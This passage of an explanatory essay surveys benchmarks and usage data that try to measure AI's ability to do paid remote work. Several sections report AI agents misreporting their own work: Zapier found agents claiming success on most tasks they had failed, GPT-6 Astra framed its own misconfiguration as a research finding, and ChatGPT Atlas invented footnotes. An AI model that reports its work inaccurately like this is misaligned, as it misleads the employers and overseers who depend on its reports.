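| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| by July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
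| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Two different scores for Fable 5 are in circulation. In early July, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the Center for AI Safety's initial figure, 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this score covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the other 22 projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

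Fable 5's score of 16.1% on 218 projects means that it passed 35 of them. If it had failed all 22 of the others, it would have scored 14.6% (35/240), still well ahead of Opus 4.8. By 23 July, the Scale Labs leaderboard showed 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of 240, and the Center for AI Safety's post now gives the same figure. Presumably the graders evaluated the remaining projects later and Fable 5 passed three of them. If so, 15.8% is the better figure because it covers all 240 projects.

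Scores have since risen well above both figures. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, almost twice the next-highest score in Anthropic's comparison. Some descriptions of the index are out of date, such as Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, which still puts the scores in the low single digits.

With 240 projects, small differences between models, such as the one-project gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, mean little. If the projects were a random sample of freelance work, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way for Fable 5 and six for Fable 5.2. The gap between those two models is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance.

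The rates in the table all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. This suggests that they include the ten published examples, although Mazeika and colleagues intended to calculate scores from only the 230 private projects. Even if a model had learned all ten examples in training, its score would rise by only about four percentage points.

Hinchcliffe (2026) calculates in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the best score has doubled roughly every three months since the launch. He warns against projecting that pace forward, because the score cannot exceed 100%. From 41.3%, it can double only once more. He also points out that the result does not mean AI will eliminate 41.3% of the world's jobs, since the index covers a restricted set of projects and leaves out much of what employment involves.

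### How much the scaffold changed

Some of the improvement up to July 2026 probably came from the software and resources the models were given. At launch, the scaffold that let models operate a computer ended each session after one hour by default, although the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Other models used a command line, with separate tools for generating images, speech and video. Manus and ChatGPT agent ran in their own scaffolds.

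In 2025, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through the command line, but only two when it operated a graphical desktop.

For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave the models up to 24 hours per project and a larger budget. The models worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D scenes, FreeCAD for technical drawings, Kdenlive for video and Audacity for sound. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI. The center extended both coding tools so that the models could take screenshots, click and type.

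The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to criticise the first agent's work. Once the first agent completes the project, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks everything against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center introduced this step because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. It found that the critic improved the results but did not say by how much.

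The same post gives no scores for older models in the new scaffold, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.17% to 8.3% came from Opus 4.8 and how much from its better setup. Most of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is probably due to the model itself, since both worked in Claude Code with a critic, yet Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 only 20. Fable 5 had a higher spending limit, $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more to run.

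The test is just as fair a measure of automation with a more generous scaffold, because professionals also use specialised software and check their work before sending it. Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to test the whole system also supports using such a scaffold. However, the index then tracks the combined progress of models and scaffolds, and a score of 2.5% in 2025 may have understated what those models could do with more time and better tools.

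### Longer projects were not harder

METR rates models by the length of task they can complete, on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this assumption by grouping the RLI projects by how many hours professionals had spent on them and calculating each model's pass rate in each group. Pass rates stayed about the same or rose slightly as the hours increased.

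The paper's explanation is that other features of a project matter more than length. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game fairly quickly, but current models cannot do either well. Digital art or a piece of software may take a person many hours, while a model finishes it in minutes.

The evidence for a completely flat relationship between project length and difficulty is fairly weak. Opus 4.8 passed only 20 projects, so a few different results could have changed the slope of its trend line. The professionals reported their own hours, and 16% of the projects have no reported time. The mix of fields could also hide a real effect of length. If the longest projects tend to be in fields where AI does well, they will not look harder overall, even if longer projects are harder within each field. The Center for AI Safety itself accepts that length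 predicts difficulty well in coding.

Other tests of paid work give mixed results on the effect of task length. Mertens and colleagues found that success fell only slightly as text-based tasks became longer, while in the 2025 GDPval results success fell steadily with length. The relationship depends on the kind of work, so a forecast based on METR's software tasks may not apply to architecture or animation. AI may also be able to complete some 100-hour commissions before it can complete certain one-hour ones.

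### Why the same model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 won or tied in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of RLI projects. Both tests use human graders and count equal quality as a success, so the pass rules alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

When the index came out, Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributed a similar gap to the instructions, arguing that GDPval describes each task in detail whereas real clients leave much unsaid. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if the brief and files contained everything needed to complete it. The apartment brief even specifies a minimum image size in pixels.

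The type of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the RLI has many projects in video, sound and 3D design. The RLI also excludes several categories of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. A model that is excellent at office documents and poor at animation will therefore do well on GDPval and badly on the RLI, and neither score estimates its performance on remote work as a whole.

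The strict pass rule also makes the automation rate a poor guide to how useful AI is. An architect might save days by starting from Fable 5's floor plan and redoing the bathroom images, but the project would still count as a failure. Leaving out this kind of help is a serious problem for an employer who wants to make staff more productive. It matters less for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. In the RLI, a person writes the brief and judges the result, and the AI has to do everything in between.

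Mazeika and colleagues also see a connection between automating remote work and general intelligence. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do the jobs they moved to next. In their view, an AI system that could do all current remote work would probably have enough general ability to learn new jobs as they appeared, provided it had not overfitted to the kinds of project it was trained on.

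That condition is hard to check with a fixed set of 240 projects, especially if developers start training their models on similar ones. Even a perfect score would leave some remote work untested, because the index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with clients or colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a 100% automation rate might still do such work worse than people.

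## The view that AI must be tested inside a real job

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the AI a complete assignment, but an employee usually has to work out what the assignment is, find the relevant files and judge when the result is good enough. Researchers at Epoch AI argue that tests that leave out these parts of a job cannot show whether AI could do the job.

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, argues for testing AI inside a real job in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He notes that AI's effects on the economy were still small even though GPT-5.2 had reached parity with experts on GDPval, and he attributes this to how researchers build tests. They want to run them quickly and often, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end point, and a high score on such tasks may not carry over to messier work. Expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's public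 tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional assignments.

OpenAI's GDPval researchers emphasised slow adoption, which could also explain the puzzle even if the test has no faults. Ho's attempt to hand over his work is more direct evidence.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

In early February 2026, Ho chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it. He counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result. He also estimated when AI would succeed.

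| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write a newsletter article from survey data | readable, but with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | mid-2028 |

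The economic model simulates the effects of AI automation and has more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built a website that predicted far less growth in world output than the real model does, but a visitor who had never seen the original would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Claude Opus 4.5's first draft of the article gave reasons why forecasters underestimated AI's progress in cybersecurity, but no evidence for those reasons. Ho gave the model two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, because his colleagues comment on his own drafts too. The model added the missing graphs and links but introduced new problems.

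The publishing task is tedious and takes a person about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers, a click that would be harmless in a test environment.

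Ho's experiment is small and personal. He picked three tasks he expected to be difficult, judged the results by his own taste and made only a modest effort to get the best out of each agent. He accepts that more skilled users could get better results. He also expects to move on to other work as AI takes over these tasks, so agents could succeed at all three without replacing him.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

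Epoch has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular evaluation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Each model received roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

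Epoch's staff graded the results with rubrics, which list requirements set at the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

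The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work or has come 65% of the way. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The clearest example comes from a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models. Astra set the token budget, a cap on how much text each model may produce, too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

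A careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing and checked the settings. Astra's mistake is also hard for others to catch, since anyone who read only the write-up would be misled about the models. Tests that supply a finished experimental design leave out this kind of error.

Fable 5.1 failed more visibly when Epoch asked it for a graphic. Epoch supplied many examples of its house style, but the model crammed in so much information that the graphic was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

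Epoch removed chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates the task in its daily work. This is good evidence that AI can reach the employee standard on at least some tasks. But removing the task makes the results harder to interpret. The leading models complete 0 of the 11 remaining tasks to standard. With the chart task included, Fable 5.1 would presumably score 1 out of 12, or about 8%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the score could stay low even while AI takes over more of the organisation's work.

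In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two new models and four others in November, and still none met the employee standard. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. Fable 5.2 did much better on the Remote Labor Index, scoring 41.3%, perhaps partly because the briefs there are complete.

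### Whole days in a simulated company

Simulating a workplace is another way to include the rest of a job in the test. ORGWorld puts agents through nine-hour working days in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the other 16 models completed fewer than 20%.

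Fable 5.2's result suggests that changing instructions and company rules are no longer a general barrier for the best model. Yet the same model failed at Epoch, where the standard was publishable research. That standard depends heavily on taste and scientific judgement, which are harder to reproduce in a simulated day.

### APEX-Agents and the cluttered office

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional talent, built simulated workplaces for three highly paid professions. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues describe the method in *APEX-Agents* (2026). Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days. One person played the customer, while others played partners, associates and analysts. They exchanged emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks.

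This produced 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 per profession, that an agent can complete only with the files and applications in one of these workplaces. The agent cannot search the web or ask for clarification.

The clutter is deliberate. Brand and Burnham found duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. In one case, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as defined by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The files cover the breach and the GDPR, but also non-EU privacy laws and another client's affairs, so an agent that reasons well from the wrong document can still give the wrong advice.

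Each task has one to ten criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. An AI judge checks them one by one. Its decisions matched those of human experts 98.5% of the time in a sample of 747. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 30% by mid-February. That score is almost ten months old and probably understates what current models can do, because results on other tests of paid work have risen so much since then.

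The agents were also inconsistent. When Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once on 36.7% of the tasks but all eight times on only 13.4%. An employer who cannot tell which attempts succeeded has to check them all.

APEX-Agents covers less of these jobs than its elaborate workplaces suggest. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival benchmark for investment banking, criticises its banking tasks as short, averaging 1.36 hours, and notes that only 17% require a file. The answer to many is a single number. One task, for example, is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of accounts. Vidgen and colleagues reply that such a number can depend on many intermediate steps, so a short answer does not make a task easy.

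Their own survey of 227 professionals shows a larger gap. Communication and meetings take up about 28% of these people's time, and the agents have nobody to talk to. Consultants spend 15% of their core working time preparing and giving presentations, but only six of the 480 tasks involve making or editing one.

### Agents' Last Exam and past projects

APEX-Agents uses invented projects. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The group, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 experts. The projects cover 55 subfields of non-physical work, from finance and law to engineering and video production.

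By June 2026 the test contained 1,490 task instances, 323 of which were still awaiting final checks. An instance is one case of a procedure with its own input files, so several instances can test the same procedure. Only 150 instances are public, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

An agent works on a virtual computer with the professional software already installed. It receives a task description and input files, and saves its deliverable in an output folder. A program then compares the deliverable with the expert's reference files, which the agent never sees, or checks it against a rubric.

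Because grading is automatic, Sun and colleagues can accept only tasks with a checkable result. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task they would reject. They would accept an assignment to reproduce an existing role-playing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. This rule excludes deciding what a new game should be like, which a games studio also needs someone to do. Agents' Last Exam therefore tests long procedures in real software much better than it tests the judgement that Epoch emphasises.

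In June, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex had the best results, but it scored less than 50% on the easiest tier and less than 10% on the hardest. The average pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1% across the mainstream combinations of model and scaffold. The 59.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is an overall score, so it does not show how Astra performed on the hardest tasks. It also does not necessarily mean that Astra completed 59.3% of the tasks, because the grading program can award partial credit.

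### AutomationBench and false reports of success

Zapier, whose software connects business applications, built AutomationBench to decide which models to use in its own products. According to Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench*, existing tests did not measure whether a model could do the work that Zapier customers automate, which often crosses several systems and departments. Agents have to complete entire workflows in multiple applications, and the final result must pass every check. The official scores come from a private set of tasks.

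Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes agents reporting success on tasks they had failed, a problem that would matter in almost any job. In one analysis, the agent reported success in 72% of Claude Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. An employer who relied on these reports would have missed most of the failures. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra made a related kind of mistake when it misread its own experiment at Epoch.

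Astra scored 41.4% at its maximum effort setting, the first result above 40%, but it still failed more than half of the workflows. OpenAI gave a score of 18.1% for the previous model, while a statement by Zapier's Wade Foster, reproduced in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, gave 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Different effort settings may explain the discrepancy.

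### Objections and replies

Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a narrow basis for conclusions about work in general, and few even for conclusions about Epoch. If they were a random sample of Epoch's tasks, a model that failed all 11 could still be able to do up to about 24% of those tasks to standard, at the 95% confidence level. To address the reliance on a single employer, Ho proposes that people in many other fields run the same kind of test on their own jobs. Larger benchmarks already cover more fields, but they are somewhat less realistic as a result.

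The employee standard may also be too strict. New employees often have to revise their first drafts and can ask questions, whereas the models had one attempt without help. "Rejected or revised" could mean anything from a changed label to a complete rewrite. Hong and colleagues accept that the models' output can be useful but point out that a person still has to find and fix every mistake. That may take a minute for a cluttered chart and much longer for a wrong token budget, because a reviewer would have to trace the error back through the experiment.

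Weak scaffolds could explain some of the low scores, particularly on APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham suspect that its large set of special-purpose tools lowered the models' scores. Many of these tools only repackage common Python software that the models can already use, and the agent has to manage the whole set itself. Brand and Burnham expect that a coding agent such as Claude Code would do better.

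*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of how tools affect office agents, ran the tasks in a different scaffold with command-line access. It warns against comparing its scores with those on the public leaderboard, which uses the maximum reasoning effort and a newer version of the simulated applications. A score on APEX-Agents therefore depends on the set-up. The objection is weaker against the Epoch results, because those models had their own workspaces and accounts, and a better scaffold would not obviously have made Astra question its finding.

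Finally, some test designers deliberately make their tasks hard for AI. The experts who wrote APEX-Agents could try out drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then revise them. Those three models scored 18.3% or 18.4%. The two top-scoring models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not used to test drafts. Surprisingly, Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The revisions may have made the tasks harder for the three models used in drafting, although Flash also used about eight times as many tokens as Pro.

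Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, defend very hard tasks because they leave room to distinguish future models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored only 12% at launch in early November, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% later that month. They reject choosing fields by O\*NET or shares of GDP, as Agents' Last Exam and GDPval do, and concentrate on work where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. This is a sensible way to rank those models, but because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty, the scores don't estimate how much ordinary work AI could take over.

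## The view that actual use and earnings are the measure

Every test described so far depends on a designer who chooses the tasks and can make them as hard or as easy as they like. People who use AI at work choose their own tasks, and someone who gives AI the same task week after week has presumably found the results worth the effort of asking and checking. On this view, records of what people delegate to AI, and of what they pay for it, show which tasks AI does well enough.

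Users have some advantages over test designers. They know their employer's files and standards, and a bad result wastes their time or embarrasses them. A log of a million conversations also covers thousands of tasks that nobody has turned into a test.

But "well enough" is a different standard from "outperform". A first draft that costs a few cents can be worth having even if a colleague would have written a better one. Researchers who collect usage records mostly treat them as early signs of economic change, without setting a threshold for AGI. The best-known threshold of this kind was a profit figure in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

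### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an index of what people use its Claude models for. The index relies on Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a tool that lets Anthropic study conversations without employees having to read them. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Claude describes each remaining group, and a model finally removes any descriptions that still contain private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49.

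In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) applied Clio to occupational tasks. They took a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude's chat service and proceeded as follows:

1. Claude matches each conversation to the O\*NET task that fits it best. Nearly 20,000 task statements are too many to compare at once, so Clio arranges them in a tree, and Claude picks a broad branch first and then narrower ones.
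2. A task counts as one that people use AI for if it turns up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.
3. The researchers calculate what share of each occupation's tasks meets that condition.
4. Claude labels each conversation as automation or augmentation, according to how the user and the model worked together.

The labels come from five patterns:

| Label | Pattern | Example |
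|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | the user asks Claude to format a document |
| Automation | Feedback loop | the user reports each new error until the code works |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | the user asks for a marketing plan, then for changes to it |
| Augmentation | Learning | the user asks how neural networks work |
| Augmentation | Validation | the user asks Claude to check a database query |

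Suppose someone pastes in a faulty Python script, tries Claude's correction and comes back with the next error message. Claude would probably match the conversation to the task of modifying software to correct errors and label it a feedback loop, which counts as automation even though the user did all the testing. A request to draft an email also counts as automation, even if the user then rewrites the whole draft in another program, where Anthropic cannot see it. Handa and colleagues accept that the true share of augmentation may be higher than the share they report.

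Clio put 94% of nearly 20,000 invented chats into the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Matching real conversations to specific kinds of work is harder. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's chat logs, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human raters agreed with each other at about 0.51 and with the model at about 0.40. The categories overlap so much that many conversations have no single correct category. Broad patterns in usage data are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one task or occupation.

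### From 36% to 49% of occupations

In the first edition, about 36% of occupations had AI use for at least a quarter of their tasks. Physical therapists were at exactly a quarter, because people asked Claude about research and patient education but not about hands-on treatment. About 11% of occupations had AI use for at least half of their tasks, and only 4% for at least three quarters. If "most" in OpenAI's charter means half of an occupation's tasks, nearly nine in ten occupations fell short, even though a task only had to appear in the logs to count.

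The figure rose from 36% to 49% by November 2025, according to Anthropic (2026), and barely changed in the February 2026 data that Anthropic (2026) published in March. The February figure seems to be the latest, since Anthropic's June report focused on other measures.

Part of the rise comes from a change in the calculation. The first figure describes a single sample, whereas the 49% pools all the samples since then, so a task that people brought to Claude only in January 2025 still counts, and the figure can never fall. The lack of change in February is more informative because it suggests that the earlier samples already included most of the occupational tasks Claude's users want help with.

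Automation has not risen steadily either. The next table shows the shares for Claude's chat service. They add up to less than 100% because some conversations fit none of the five patterns.

| Data from | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 55% |
| March 2025 | 42% | 55% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. Between August and November, the company also switched to a newer model for labelling conversations, though it has found such changes usually have modest effects. Whatever the reason, Claude became more capable during 2025 without users consistently handing over more of each task.

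### Success, autonomy and human time

Fifteen conversations would be enough to add a task to the first index, even if all of them failed. To correct for this, Anthropic (2026) added several measures in January 2026. Claude now also answers questions about each conversation, including whether it completed the task, how long a person would have needed without AI, and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much freedom the user gave it to make decisions.

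Autonomy in this sense differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user hands over the whole task, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make.

Anthropic applied the new measures to chat conversations and API traffic from November 2025. Businesses use the API to build Claude into their own software.

| Measure | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
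| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| Directive | 32% | 64% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 67% | 49% |
| Estimated time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time for a person with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

Claude completes a smaller share of API tasks than of chat tasks, even though API tasks are shorter on average. Anthropic suggests that chat users succeed more often because they can clarify a request and correct mistakes as they go. If so, the 67% success rate in chat is partly due to the users, and a test of "highly autonomous" systems should not credit the AI with that part.

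Limits in the data may also explain part of the gap. Anthropic can analyse API traffic only as single requests and responses, some of them from the middle of a longer session, so Claude may have to judge success from only part of a session. In both columns, Claude is assessing its own company's product. Anthropic compared its measures with human ratings on a small set of transcripts and claims only that the measures are directionally correct.

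How much freedom people give Claude also depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, in June 2026. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The difference persisted when the products ran the same model. This fits Morris and colleagues' argument that an autonomy level is a choice about how to use a system.

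With success rates and time estimates, Anthropic could calculate what it calls effective AI coverage, the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

coverage = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ

Here *t* is a task's share of working time and *q* is Claude's success rate on it, which is 0 for tasks that don't appear in the logs. This is the same weighted sum that a task-share test uses, but with a success rate instead of a strict pass or fail.

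Weighting tasks by time changes which occupations look most affected. People use Claude for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the job, and Claude does it well. Microbiologists look less affected after weighting, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the most time-consuming one, hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

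### Why other companies get different shares

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to estimate where AI could be useful, beyond where people already use it. They analysed about 100,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. They used a similar number of rated conversations to study user feedback.

The study used O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which many occupations share, instead of its occupation-specific tasks. GPT-4o identified every activity that matched the user's goal and, separately, every activity that the AI performed. If someone asks how to repair a pump, for example, the user's goal is repairing equipment, and the AI's activity is explaining technical details.

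An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. An occupation's applicability score is then the sum, over the activities that count, of

importance × completion rate × scope

Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which a model judged that the AI finished the task. Scope is the share in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score for user goals and one for AI actions, then average the two.

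Suppose a job is half writing and half lifting. If the AI completes 80% of the writing requests and shows at least moderate scope in 50% of them, writing contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. Lifting contributes nothing, so the job's score is 0.20, even though people use AI for an activity that makes up half of the job.

Media and communication workers had the highest average score of any occupational group, 0.38, compared with 0.29 for computer occupations and 0.04 for home health aides and nursing assistants. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that the absolute scores depend heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, which they chose because it separates occupations well, so a score of 0.38 doesn't mean that AI can do 38% of the work. The data are from 2024, but Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to Microsoft's M365 Copilot in *AI in the Enterprise*. People use that product almost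 exclusively for work, so its logs contain far fewer requests for recipes and holiday plans.

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), also sorts conversations by work activity, but it does not convert the results into scores for occupations, so it has no figure comparable to Anthropic's 49%. Tomlinson and colleagues note that writing is more common in ChatGPT use, while Claude is used more for coding and mathematics.

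The three companies' results differ partly because their users want different things and partly because the researchers count differently. When someone asks for help with an advertisement, Anthropic credits one task in one occupation. Microsoft credits the activity of writing commercial material in every occupation that involves it, so AI appears useful in far more jobs. Microsoft also lowers the score when AI fails or gives only narrow help, whereas Anthropic's 49% figure includes any task that enough people tried.

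*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. The study analysed about 15 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search over two weeks in April 2026. It found AI use in 68% of occupations, and in the median occupation with any use, AI was used for 21% of tasks. At least half of those occupations are therefore below a quarter of tasks, so no more than about 34% of all occupations reach that level, compared with 49% in Anthropic's data. Google's sample was much larger, but it covered only two weeks and left out paid API traffic, where much business use takes place.

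Such figures are easy to misread. The 21% figure in Axios' *Google* (2026) is the share of an occupation's listed tasks that appear in Google's data, although the article reported it as the share of tasks for which the average worker uses AI. A task can appear in the data because a small fraction of the people in that occupation tried AI on it once, or because someone outside the occupation asked a similar question.

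### Users choose what to hand over

People avoid giving AI tasks they expect it to fail at. Suppose an accountant has 100 tasks, of which AI could do 40 well. She gives it the 30 she trusts it with, and it does 27 of them well. The usage logs show a 90% success rate, although AI could do only 40% of her work well. They also leave out the other 13 tasks it could have done well.

Anthropic's data suggest this effect is large. In METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. In Anthropic's API traffic, success fell to 50% at 3.5-hour tasks, and in chat the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to users choosing suitable tasks and partly to chat users breaking long tasks into steps. It adds that a better model might not raise these success rates, because people would give it harder work.

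Skill in using AI matters too. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was still about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude.

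One company's customers don't represent the economy either. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage records, and roughly 30% of them worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of employed Americans. These users also reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the index recorded for their occupations. Many of the people in the logs aren't working. Only 14% of the Google interactions concerned work, and a question about diet may come from a dietitian or from someone who wants to lose weight. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate AI use for some tasks because they cannot tell professionals from novices.

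Anthropic is an extreme case of heavy use. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Agents therefore accounted for about 86% of all the hours, but this is not the same as doing 86% of the work, because an hour of an agent's time may produce a great deal or nothing that anyone keeps. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve, and employees have started building tools to monitor the agents.

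### Profit as a definition of AGI

Revenue from customers is harder to dismiss than trial use, and the $100 billion condition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly made earnings a test for AGI. When The Information reported the condition in December 2024, OpenAI was losing money and, as The Decoder noted, did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

According to the passage from The Information that Willison quotes, the figure was the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, not an estimate of what human work is worth. If the investors had negotiated twice as much, AGI would have had to be twice as profitable. Profit also depends on competition and costs. A system that could do nearly every job might earn little if rivals sold something equally good at cost. A company could also earn $100 billion from a system that does only one thing very well, such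 as placing advertisements. Because the definition referred to the ability to generate profits, someone would still have had to forecast whether a system could earn that much.

AGI still mattered commercially after the expert panel replaced this test in October 2025. OpenAI said at the time that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Those rights included offering OpenAI's API on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

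That arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that it said would give both companies more predictability. Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes the new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap, through 2030. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they will continue whether or not anyone decides that OpenAI has built AGI.

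## The view that economic work is the wrong test of AGI

Some researchers reject all of these measures, from graded deliverables to earnings, because they do not think general intelligence consists of doing paid work well.

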